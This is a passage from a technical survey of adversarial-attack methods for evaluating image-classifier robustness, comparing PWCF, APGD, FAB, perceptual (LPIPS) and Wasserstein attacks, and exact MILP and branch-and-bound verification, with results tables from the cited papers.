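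The test can also pass when gradients are uninformative. If a model's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the starting image counts as stationary and an attack could stop there. After a failed attack, the evaluator can conclude from stationarity only that more iterations from the same point are unlikely to help.

### Results at a fixed budget

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with APGD on adversarially trained models. The three CIFAR-10 models were trained against attacks in the same norm used to test them. The ImageNet-100 model was trained against perturbations limited by a perceptual distance, which compares images through a network's internal features. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

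| Test and budget | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | Both APGD runs | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 73.29% | 0.97% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.92% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.33% | 67.26% |
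| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.20% | 45.12% |

With the margin loss, PWCF and APGD are within 0.6 points of each other in every row, with PWCF slightly ahead in both ℓ2 tests and slightly behind in the rest. This is impressive for a solver that was not designed for attacks. It also suggests that APGD's iteration limit does not make it seriously unreliable. If APGD missed many adversarial examples by stopping at its default limit, a solver that ran until it met a stationarity test should have found more of them.

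Combining all the runs gives the lowest accuracy, as Liang and colleagues emphasise, but most of the improvement comes from running APGD with both losses. On ImageNet-100, adding a run with the second loss to the better APGD run lowers accuracy by 1.58 points for each norm. Adding both PWCF runs lowers it by a further 0.40 points for ℓ2 and 0.08 for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, adding PWCF lowers accuracy by 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 test images.

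The comparison also leaves out targeted losses, which lowered accuracy by at least 0.4 points on nearly every photograph classifier in Croce and Hein's tests. An evaluator with extra time would therefore probably gain more from using a targeted loss than from changing the solver.

Cross-entropy works well in PWCF with ℓ2 budgets but fails with ℓ∞ budgets, where it lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about two points. Liang and colleagues suggest that its gradient grows with the loss until it outweighs the constraints. But their plot shows the gradient with respect to the probability of the correct class, not the image. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image add up to less than 1, while the margin loss gives a weight of 1 to a single direction. If their explanation is right, the margin loss should cause at least as much trouble.

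The different caps may matter more. The margin loss becomes flat almost as soon as the attack succeeds, while cross-entropy keeps rising until the probability of the correct class falls below 10%. But the caps don't fully explain the results either. In 2022, Liang and colleagues used a much higher cap of 10 on cross-entropy, and PWCF left the same CIFAR-10 model with 73.6% accuracy.

Between the two papers, the ℓ∞ result improved from 72.8% to 68.20% with the margin loss but worsened from 73.6% to 88.71% with cross-entropy. One change was that the earlier version enforced the box constraint by clipping the image inside the network, while the later one used folding. Neither paper tests which changes were responsible. Differences of about 5 and 15 points on one model show that the details of the formulation can matter far more than the choice between PWCF and APGD.

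### Radii and running time

For the min-radius form, Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with FAB on the same small sets of images. The table shows the average radius each attack found and the average difference per image, where a negative number means PWCF found smaller radii on average.

| Dataset and norm | FAB | PWCF | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
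| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | −1.89 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | −0.019 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 435.4 | 408.1 | −27.31 | 70.55 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | −0.042 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

(The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ row contains an inconsistency in the original, since two equal means cannot differ by 0.0008.)

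PWCF's clearest advantage is with the ℓ1 norm, where its average radius was 14% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 6% smaller on ImageNet-100. Each set had fewer than 90 images, but both differences are between three and four standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ℓ2 differences are less than one standard error. On ImageNet-100 with the ℓ∞ norm, FAB was about 3% better, and that difference is also too large to be chance alone.

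Neither attack is dependable on individual images. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the difference between their radii had a standard deviation of about 5, while the average radius was only 12 to 14. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller result gives a more reliable radius for a particular image. FAB was the only competitor in this test, so the ℓ1 result does not show that PWCF would beat newer minimum-norm attacks such as FMN or ALMA.

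On the same graphics processor, PWCF took about ten times as long as APGD in the max-loss form. Each PWCF iteration requires more work because it solves at least two quadratic problems, one for the direction and one for the stopping test, and its line search may evaluate the network several times. In the min-radius form, PWCF was faster than FAB on average, except for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. One reason is that FAB computes a gradient for every class it considers, while PWCF computes only the gradient of the current margin.

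Liang and colleagues recommend PWCF for evaluations where accuracy matters more than speed, and advise against it for adversarial training. They say they did not intend it to beat the best existing attacks for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Its strongest practical advantage is handling distances such as ℓ1.5 or a perceptual distance, for which standard PGD has no ready projection.

### Why different attacks find different perturbations

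Two attacks can fool a model by changing the same image in very different ways. Liang and colleagues measured how widely a perturbation spreads over the image by dividing its ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm. This ratio is 1 if only one value changes and √n if all n values change by the same amount. The earlier perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has a ratio of 0.07/0.05 = 1.4, and changing all four values by 0.03 would give 2.

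They computed this ratio for 500 ImageNet-100 images. For max-loss attacks, they used a model without adversarial training so that every attack would succeed and the results would cover the same images. As expected, ℓ1 attacks changed the fewest values and ℓ∞ attacks spread their changes most evenly. The loss also affected sparsity, more for PWCF than for APGD. For a given norm and loss, PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than APGD's, and in the min-radius form they varied more than FAB's.

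Neither the margin loss nor cross-entropy consistently produces perturbations with more values close to zero. On one photograph of a fish, PWCF's ℓ2 perturbation had more of these values with the margin loss than with cross-entropy. Liang and colleagues report the opposite for the same photograph with an ℓ1 budget in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose an image has two pixels, the ℓ1 budget is 1, and the model is wrong whenever the two changes add up to at least 0.6. The perturbations (0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) both succeed within the budget, although one changes a single pixel and the other changes both. If the loss depends only on whether the model is wrong, these points and infinitely many others are equally good solutions. An attack's starting point and path determine which one it returns.

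The usual budgets are large enough to allow many such choices. PWCF's median ℓ1 radius on CIFAR-10 was well below the standard budget of 12. The patterns can also differ in the min-radius form. In the example, (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.3) reach the boundary with the same ℓ1 size.

Loss clipping probably explains part of the variety in PWCF's solutions. Every allowed point with a margin of at least 0.01 is an equally good solution, so PWCF can stop at the first one it reaches. APGD continues to raise the loss, which pushes images towards a smaller set of points where the margin is high. The variety may therefore come from the clipped loss as much as from the solver.

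Liang and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy estimate of robust accuracy requires many solvers, to cover as many patterns as possible. Their sparsity measurements alone don't establish this, because when every attack on a model succeeds, finding a different perturbation doesn't increase the number of images fooled. The direct evidence is the combined result on robust models, where PWCF's extra adversarial examples lowered accuracy by at most 0.40 points.

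They also suggest that the patterns explain why robustness to one norm often fails to carry over to another. A network trained on one attack's perturbations may not resist perturbations with different patterns. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training networks on a wider range of patterns.

### Later experience with PyGRANSO

No independent replication of PWCF's attack results seems to have appeared by late 2026, but researchers in other fields have tested PyGRANSO, the solver it uses. *Robust upper estimates for topological entropy via nonlinear constrained optimization* (2025), a study of dynamical systems, compared PyGRANSO with an older sequential quadratic solver available in the Python library SciPy. The older solver converged better and took much less time on the study's nonsmooth problems, even though it was designed for smooth problems and PyGRANSO accepts nonsmooth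 ones.

Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly (2026), in *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation*, examined what happens when PyGRANSO starts exactly on a kink. Their test problem has two variables and the objective

$$8\,|x_1^2 - x_2| + (1 - x_1)^2$$

with upper limits on both variables. At the starting point (1, 1), the expression inside the absolute value is zero and the constraints do not yet hold. PyGRANSO failed before it accepted a single step. Automatic differentiation returns only one gradient at such a point, so the solver has no information about how the function behaves on the other side of the kink.

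Hückelheim and colleagues then supplied the gradients of the neighbouring smooth pieces, and the solver reached a valid stationary point in 18 iterations. On a second small problem, the same change reduced the number of iterations from 15 to one. They present the two problems as illustrations rather than a broad comparison.

PWCF starts from random points, so an attack is unlikely to begin exactly on a kink of the network, though it may come close to many during the search. Supplying every neighbouring gradient would be difficult for a deep network, because the number of combinations can double with each ReLU near its kink. Twenty such ReLUs could require more than a million gradients at a single point.

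## What can be done when the distance has no simple projection?

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms compare two images one colour value at a time, which poorly matches how people see. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) illustrates this with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right barely alters what it shows, but changes some pixels by the maximum amount, so the ℓ∞ distance is as large as it can be. Turning every pixel slightly greyer gives a small ℓ∞ distance, so a small ℓ∞ budget allows this change but not the shift.

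Researchers have proposed distances that follow perception more closely than the standard norms do. PGD can still compute the gradient of the loss, but it must move to the nearest allowed image after each step, and most of these distances have no formula for finding that image. An attacker can approximate the projection, replace the constraint with a penalty, take Frank-Wolfe steps or use a general-purpose solver. The choice of method can matter far more than it does for the standard norms. In one case below, it changes a model's measured accuracy by more than 60 points.

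### Other ℓp norms

The mildest case is an ℓp norm with an unusual p. Projecting a perturbation v onto an ℓ1.5 ball shrinks the size of each entry from |vᵢ| to the value zᵢ that satisfies

$$z_i + 1.5\,\lambda \sqrt{z_i} = |v_i|$$

where one λ, shared by all entries, makes the result fit the budget. Each equation is a quadratic in √zᵢ, and a bisection search finds λ. The projection is therefore computable, though it takes more work than clipping. The Frank-Wolfe step of Chen and colleagues also covers every p above 1. Liang and colleagues go too far in placing such norms beyond the reach of existing methods, but their solver, PWCF, does avoid the derivation.

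PWCF's ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 results were checked against each other because there was no other attack to compare them with. The consistency test described earlier used only 60 images, so the 13% that survived at 1.2 times their estimated ℓ1.5 radius amounts to eight images.

PWCF's estimates also passed a check that each image's ℓ1.5 radius was at least its ℓ2 radius, and its ℓ2 radius at least its ℓ8 radius. True radii must have this order, because the ℓp norm of a fixed perturbation never rises as p increases. But the check is weak, because estimates could be badly wrong and still be in the right order. For example, if a perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, its ℓ1.5 norm is almost four times its ℓ2 norm, and its ℓ8 norm is about a twentieth of its ℓ2 norm.

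### Measuring distance with a network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a distance by Zhang and colleagues, compares what a neural network computes from two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it as the limit on an attack. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers called activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

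$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaling each vector to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4 makes the contribution to the distance about 0.14.

To compare LPIPS with human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an altered one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance, computed with an early image network, AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs people called different. The correlation for ℓ2 distance was lower. Because these are averages over whole attacks, they are weaker evidence of how well LPIPS ranks two changes to one photograph.

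### Attacks with a perceptual budget

An LPIPS ball is not convex, and computing the distance from the pixels takes millions of network operations. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), approximates both the step and the projection in each PGD iteration.

To choose the step, PPGD treats the features as linear near the current image. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels, and g the gradient of the loss. The best step of LPIPS length η points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Suppose the gradient is again (3, −4) and the second pixel affects the features twice as strongly as the first. Then JᵀJ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and the best direction is (3, −1). The step favours the first pixel, although the second has the larger gradient, because the same change to the second adds more LPIPS distance. Inverting JᵀJ for a real network would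 take too much computation, so PPGD approximates the answer with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways to approximate the projection. Bisection moves back along the straight line to the original image until the distance is within the limit. Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance and usually reaches the limit in two or three steps. Neither is guaranteed to find the nearest allowed image, and the choice between them has a large effect. On a network trained to resist perceptual attacks, switching from bisection to Newton's method lowered accuracy under PPGD from 45.2% to 28.7%. When the features came from the attacked network instead of AlexNet, the same switch raised accuracy from 43.3% to 49.7%.

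Their Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did. It maximises

$$\ell(y, f(x')) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

starting with λ at 0.01. It runs five rounds of gradient steps, multiplies λ by 10 after any round that ends outside the budget, and projects the final image if it is still outside. On the same network, LPA left an accuracy of 2.4% with the Newton projection. LPA also needs less computation. With 40 steps per round, AlexNet features and ten bisection steps per projection, PPGD makes 800 forward and 800 backward passes through the networks, and LPA makes 612 and 412.

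Fast-LPA, a version of LPA for adversarial training, runs a single round in which λ rises from 1 to 10, and it skips the final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues consider it unusable for evaluation because its images may exceed the budget.

PWCF treats the LPIPS limit as another constraint and needs only its gradient. Liang and colleagues compared it with the three attacks on the ImageNet-100 validation set, using a budget of 0.5. The model had been adversarially trained against AlexNet-based LPIPS attacks. An attack succeeded if its final image fooled the model and stayed within the budget.

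| Attack | Cross-entropy: success | Cross-entropy: over budget | Margin: success | Margin: over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 25.5% | 5.44% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 3.54% | 73.8% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| PWCF | 93.6% | 0.62% | 100% | 0% |

Without a check for violations of the distance limit, Fast-LPA could appear to succeed on up to 98.4% of images with the margin loss, slightly ahead of LPA. That figure would be meaningless, because any attack can fool a model by replacing the image. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy only if every adversarial example counted is within the limit. Projection guarantees this for PGD with the usual norms, but a penalty does not, so the evaluator has to measure the distance of each final image.

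PWCF beats LPA by three points with the margin loss and by 13 with cross-entropy. Its lead over PPGD may be partly due to how Liang and colleagues ran PPGD. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own results, a model with the same kind of training misclassified about 69% of images under PPGD at this budget.

The test is also easy for a good solver. Using the min-radius form, PWCF found an adversarial example well inside the budget for each of 85 images. Liang and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. The small radii alone don't establish this, because the model may just not be robust. In the more relevant human study, people called 27% of LPA's altered photographs at a budget of 0.5 different from the originals, compared with 11% and 12% for the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets on ImageNet-100. For PPGD at 0.5, the figure was 9%, so equal LPIPS budgets do not guarantee equally visible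 changes.

A network that measures distance can itself have adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes how PGD can alter a reference image so that a metric rates the wrong one of two pictures as the closer match. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS that resists these attacks. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against LPIPS attacks had some robustness to them, but was highly vulnerable when the same attacks used R-LPIPS to limit the change. Part of the drop may come from scale, since the same numerical limit can allow larger changes under one metric than under the other. Readers therefore need to know which network measured the distance to interpret a perceptual robustness figure.

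### Moving pixel mass

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a quantity of sand and measures the work needed to rearrange one image into another. A transport plan Π lists how much brightness moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and C gives the distance between them:

$$W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

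If the total brightness is 1, a budget of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of it by one pixel, or 5% by two. Even computing this distance requires solving an optimisation problem, and PGD would have to solve a harder one after every step.

Wong and colleagues made the projection fast enough to be practical by letting brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, which leaves at most 25 destinations per pixel. They also added an entropy term, which favours plans that spread each pixel's brightness over many destinations. The smoothed problem can be solved quickly with a method based on the Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix. With a budget of 0.1, their attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%.

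This projection returns a point inside the ball, but not the nearest one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) measured the error on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the Sinkhorn version left them between 0.27 and 0.44 apart, depending on the smoothing. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, yet the distance fell to 0.56 or less. In an attack with small steps, each projection therefore pulls the image back towards the original, which keeps the search near the centre of the ball.

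Wu and colleagues search over transport plans instead of images, which makes the constraints simpler. Each row of the plan must add up to the brightness of its pixel, and the total cost must fit the budget. Their exact projection subtracts λC from the plan, projects each row separately, and adjusts λ by bisection until the cost fits, usually in 15 rounds. Their second attack uses Frank-Wolfe steps with a little entropic regularization, because without it the solution can be unstable and exceed the budget.

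The table gives accuracy under each attack. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the smoothing in the Sinkhorn projection. Smoothing weaker than the "weak" setting failed numerically.

| Test and budget | Sinkhorn, strong | Sinkhorn, weak | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 91.2% | 82.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
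| ImageNet (100 images), 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

With the exact projection, the attack did about as much damage on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.005 as Wong and colleagues had reported at 0.1. Frank-Wolfe was nearly as strong, and each iteration of its inner calculation took a third to a half as long.

The attack's strength also depends on the step. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) kept a Sinkhorn-type projection but changed the step. At one mid-range budget, the original attack left Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 82% accuracy. A larger step lowered this to 55%, and using the gradient's direction instead of its sign lowered it to 20%. This fits Wu and colleagues' account, since a larger step can exceed the pull towards the centre.

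The box constraint causes a further difficulty because clipping a pixel that exceeds 1 removes some brightness, and the Wasserstein distance compares only images with equal total brightness. When Hu and colleagues combined clipping with their stronger attack, the images exceeded the perturbation budget by 50% on average, so they built the upper limit on pixel values into the projection. Wu and colleagues instead correct the image once, at the end. This weakens the attack, raising accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.005. They did not apply the correction to the Sinkhorn attack, so their comparison, if anything, favors that attack.

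Hu and colleagues also found a loophole in the definition. Wong and colleagues scaled every image to a total brightness of 1 before measuring the distance, so dimming an image adds nothing to the distance. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made their robust MNIST model misclassify 86% of test images at a Wasserstein distance of zero. The repaired definition requires the total brightness to stay the same.

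### Constraints proposed in 2026

Some newer constraints are designed with the projection in mind. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) measure a perturbation δ by its response to Gabor functions, which are short waves at particular positions and orientations. They argue that this is closer to human vision than pixel norms are. They require δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M is the same for every image. The allowed set is an ellipsoid, which is convex, so the nearest allowed point is unique. The best step points along M⁻¹g, just as PPGD's points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, except that J changes at each step.

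Attacks still use penalties when the distance is more complicated. *ARMOR++* (2026), which presents an attack on deepfake detectors, combines an ℓ∞ budget with a minimum score on SSIM, an older measure of image similarity. The attack clips to the ℓ∞ budget but handles SSIM with a penalty because SSIM is nonlinear.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) caps the change to each colour value, in addition to the usual ℓ1 budget and box. The projection works like Croce and Hein's for the ℓ1 ball and the box, but with tighter limits on each value. Projecting during the attack kept the success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation to the cap, because the attack could use the freed budget on other pixels.

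On undefended models, caps of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the original success rate in all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. For ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet vision transformer, a cap of 4/255 raised the success rate from 63.50% to 67.25%. A cap could not raise the success rate of an exact solver, because every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of the images.

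## How close do gradient attacks come to the true optimum?

A stronger attack can show that a weaker one missed adversarial examples, but not how many both missed. Counting those requires a method that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Such exact methods exist for ReLU networks, but they are slow, so most direct comparisons with gradient attacks use small networks.

### Turning a ReLU network into a mixed-integer program

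A ReLU is active when its input is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. With the set of active ReLUs fixed, every logit is a linear function of the image. Finding the worst image within an ℓ∞ budget is then a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. In a mixed-integer linear program, some variables must be whole numbers, which lets the solver also choose which ReLUs are active.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. If s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then y = max(s, 0) is equivalent to

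$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge s, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le s - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

When a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires s to be at most 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth constraints make y equal to s, and the first requires s to be at least 0. A ReLU needs no binary variable if its input cannot change sign over the allowed set.

Take an image with a single pixel of value 0.50, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and a network with two ReLUs. If δ is the change to the pixel, let the ReLUs receive δ and −δ − 0.02, and let the margin loss be

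$$m = -0.2 + y_1 + 3y_2$$

The first input ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and the second from −0.12 to 0.08, so the constraints for the second ReLU are

$$y_2 \ge 0, \quad y_2 \ge -\delta - 0.02, \quad y_2 \le 0.08\,a_2, \quad y_2 \le -\delta - 0.02 + 0.12(1-a_2)$$

The two binary variables leave four cases to solve:

| a₁ | a₂ | Possible δ | Highest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.02 to 0 | −0.20 |
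| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 to −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | none | – |

The true maximum margin is 0.04, so lowering the pixel to 0.40 fools the model. PGD with small steps would find this from only 40% of random starting points. From any start above 0, it climbs to δ = 0.1 and stops there with a margin of −0.10. Between −0.02 and 0, the gradient is zero, so it does not move. The min-radius form uses the same constraints but minimises |δ| subject to m ≥ 0, which gives a robustness radius of about 0.087.

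An ℓ1 distance also keeps the problem linear, while an ℓ2 distance makes the objective quadratic.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a logical search over cases with a solver for arithmetic. It extends the simplex method for linear programs. The algorithm lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Given a distance, it either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none, so a binary search over distances gives the robustness radius to any chosen precision.

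### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every three-term clause in a list has at least one true term. It converts any such list into a network. Inputs near 0 stand for false and inputs near 1 stand for true, small groups of ReLUs compute the clauses, and the output reaches a required range only if every clause holds. A method that quickly solved the attack problem on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

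The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but when the perturbation budget is small, most ReLUs can't change state. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of identical architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs. In the network trained with a method designed to make proofs easy, about 121 ReLUs per image could change state, and the solver took 3.5 seconds on average. In the network with ordinary adversarial training, about 546 could change state, and the solver took 136 seconds on average. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs took only 15 seconds per image, because fewer than 2% of them could change state.

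Even networks that encode 3-SAT are not always hard in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing programs solved all 100.

NP-completeness is also weak evidence about how often PGD fails. It means there is almost certainly no fast attack that succeeds on every network, but a fast attack could still find nearly every adversarial example on the networks people train.

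### How far attacks fall short

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to measure how far the Carlini–Wagner attack's results are from the true optimum. The MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They targeted each of the nine wrong classes for ten images, giving 90 cases per norm, and repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. Each search started from the attack's result and narrowed down the minimum distance to within 0.001. The table includes only the cases Reluplex finished.

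| Network and norm | Cases finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The last column averages the reductions for individual cases, so it differs from the reduction in the average distance.)

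Excluding the row with six cases, the attack's perturbations were roughly 7% to 13% larger than necessary on average. Carlini and Wagner designed the attack for ℓ2, so some of the gap may come from using it with other norms. The unfinished cases could have larger or smaller gaps.

In many cases the gap was much larger than average, with the proven minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target class. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough for the attack to converge to it, but random initial steps did not help much, which suggests that random restarts are an inefficient way to fix this kind of failure.

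Carlini and colleagues interpret the result as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks are close to optimal. This interpretation is reasonable for the average case, and helps justify using such attacks in adversarial training. The same experiment proved that adversarial training worked on this network. In the 35 cases that finished for both versions of the network, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance fell in seven of them.

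Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples at a fixed budget. The next table restates their error rates as robust accuracy. It covers networks trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss. The four MNIST networks share one architecture, but each was trained for the budget shown.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
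| MNIST, 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% |

The CIFAR-10 rows give ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. On every network, the exact search succeeded on all the images where PGD had succeeded and on some where PGD had failed.

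PGD did worse as the MNIST budget grew. At a budget of 0.1, it missed about 11% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, and at 0.4 it missed about 43%. In a further test with one random start per image, PGD nearly always succeeded when an image's true radius was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the radius approached the budget. When the radius is close to the budget, only a small part of the ball is likely to lead to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues point out that if training placed many adversarial examples just inside the budget, the network would look robust to PGD without being so.

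These figures describe PGD as evaluators used it in 2017, before they adopted targeted losses and adaptive step sizes. PGD also came closer to the optimum on a small MNIST network with ordinary adversarial training, where it left 90.97% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and the true value was 90.26%.

### Branch and bound as an attack

Modern exact methods use branch and bound to avoid solving every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. They first quickly compute an upper limit on the margin over the whole allowed set. If the limit is negative, no adversarial example exists. Otherwise, they pick a ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that the limits become tighter because the verifier no longer has to approximate that ReLU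 in either case.

The two-ReLU example shows the procedure with a budget of 0.08. Treated separately, the ReLUs can output at most 0.08 and 0.06, so the margin is at most −0.2 + 0.08 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.06. This limit is positive and settles nothing. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases:

- **Active:** δ is at least 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is at most −0.12.
- **Inactive:** the first ReLU outputs 0, so the margin is at most −0.02.

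Both limits are negative, which proves that the model is right everywhere within the budget. With a budget of 0.1, the limit in the inactive case is 0.04, and the point that reaches it, δ = −0.1, is a real adversarial example.

With larger networks, the point that reaches the bound may exist only in the approximation, so the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs each such point through the real network to check whether it is adversarial. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that branch and bound can also handle activation functions other than ReLU if suitable bounds can be computed for them.

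A search over ReLU states can serve purely as an attack, without trying to prove anything. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) optimises directly over the regions in which the network is linear. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, which uses branch and bound with bounds computed on a GPU. Gradient attacks move through the space of images and can get stuck at a local maximum. BaB-Attack chooses which ReLUs are active, so it can jump to a part of the allowed set that no uphill path reaches.

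Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that no verifier had proved robust and that had survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. It found adversarial examples for some of them, and it succeeded more often and ran faster than attacks based on general mixed-integer solvers. Even very heavy gradient attacks therefore miss some adversarial examples. But the test used only images on which the gradient attacks had already failed, so it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary test images.

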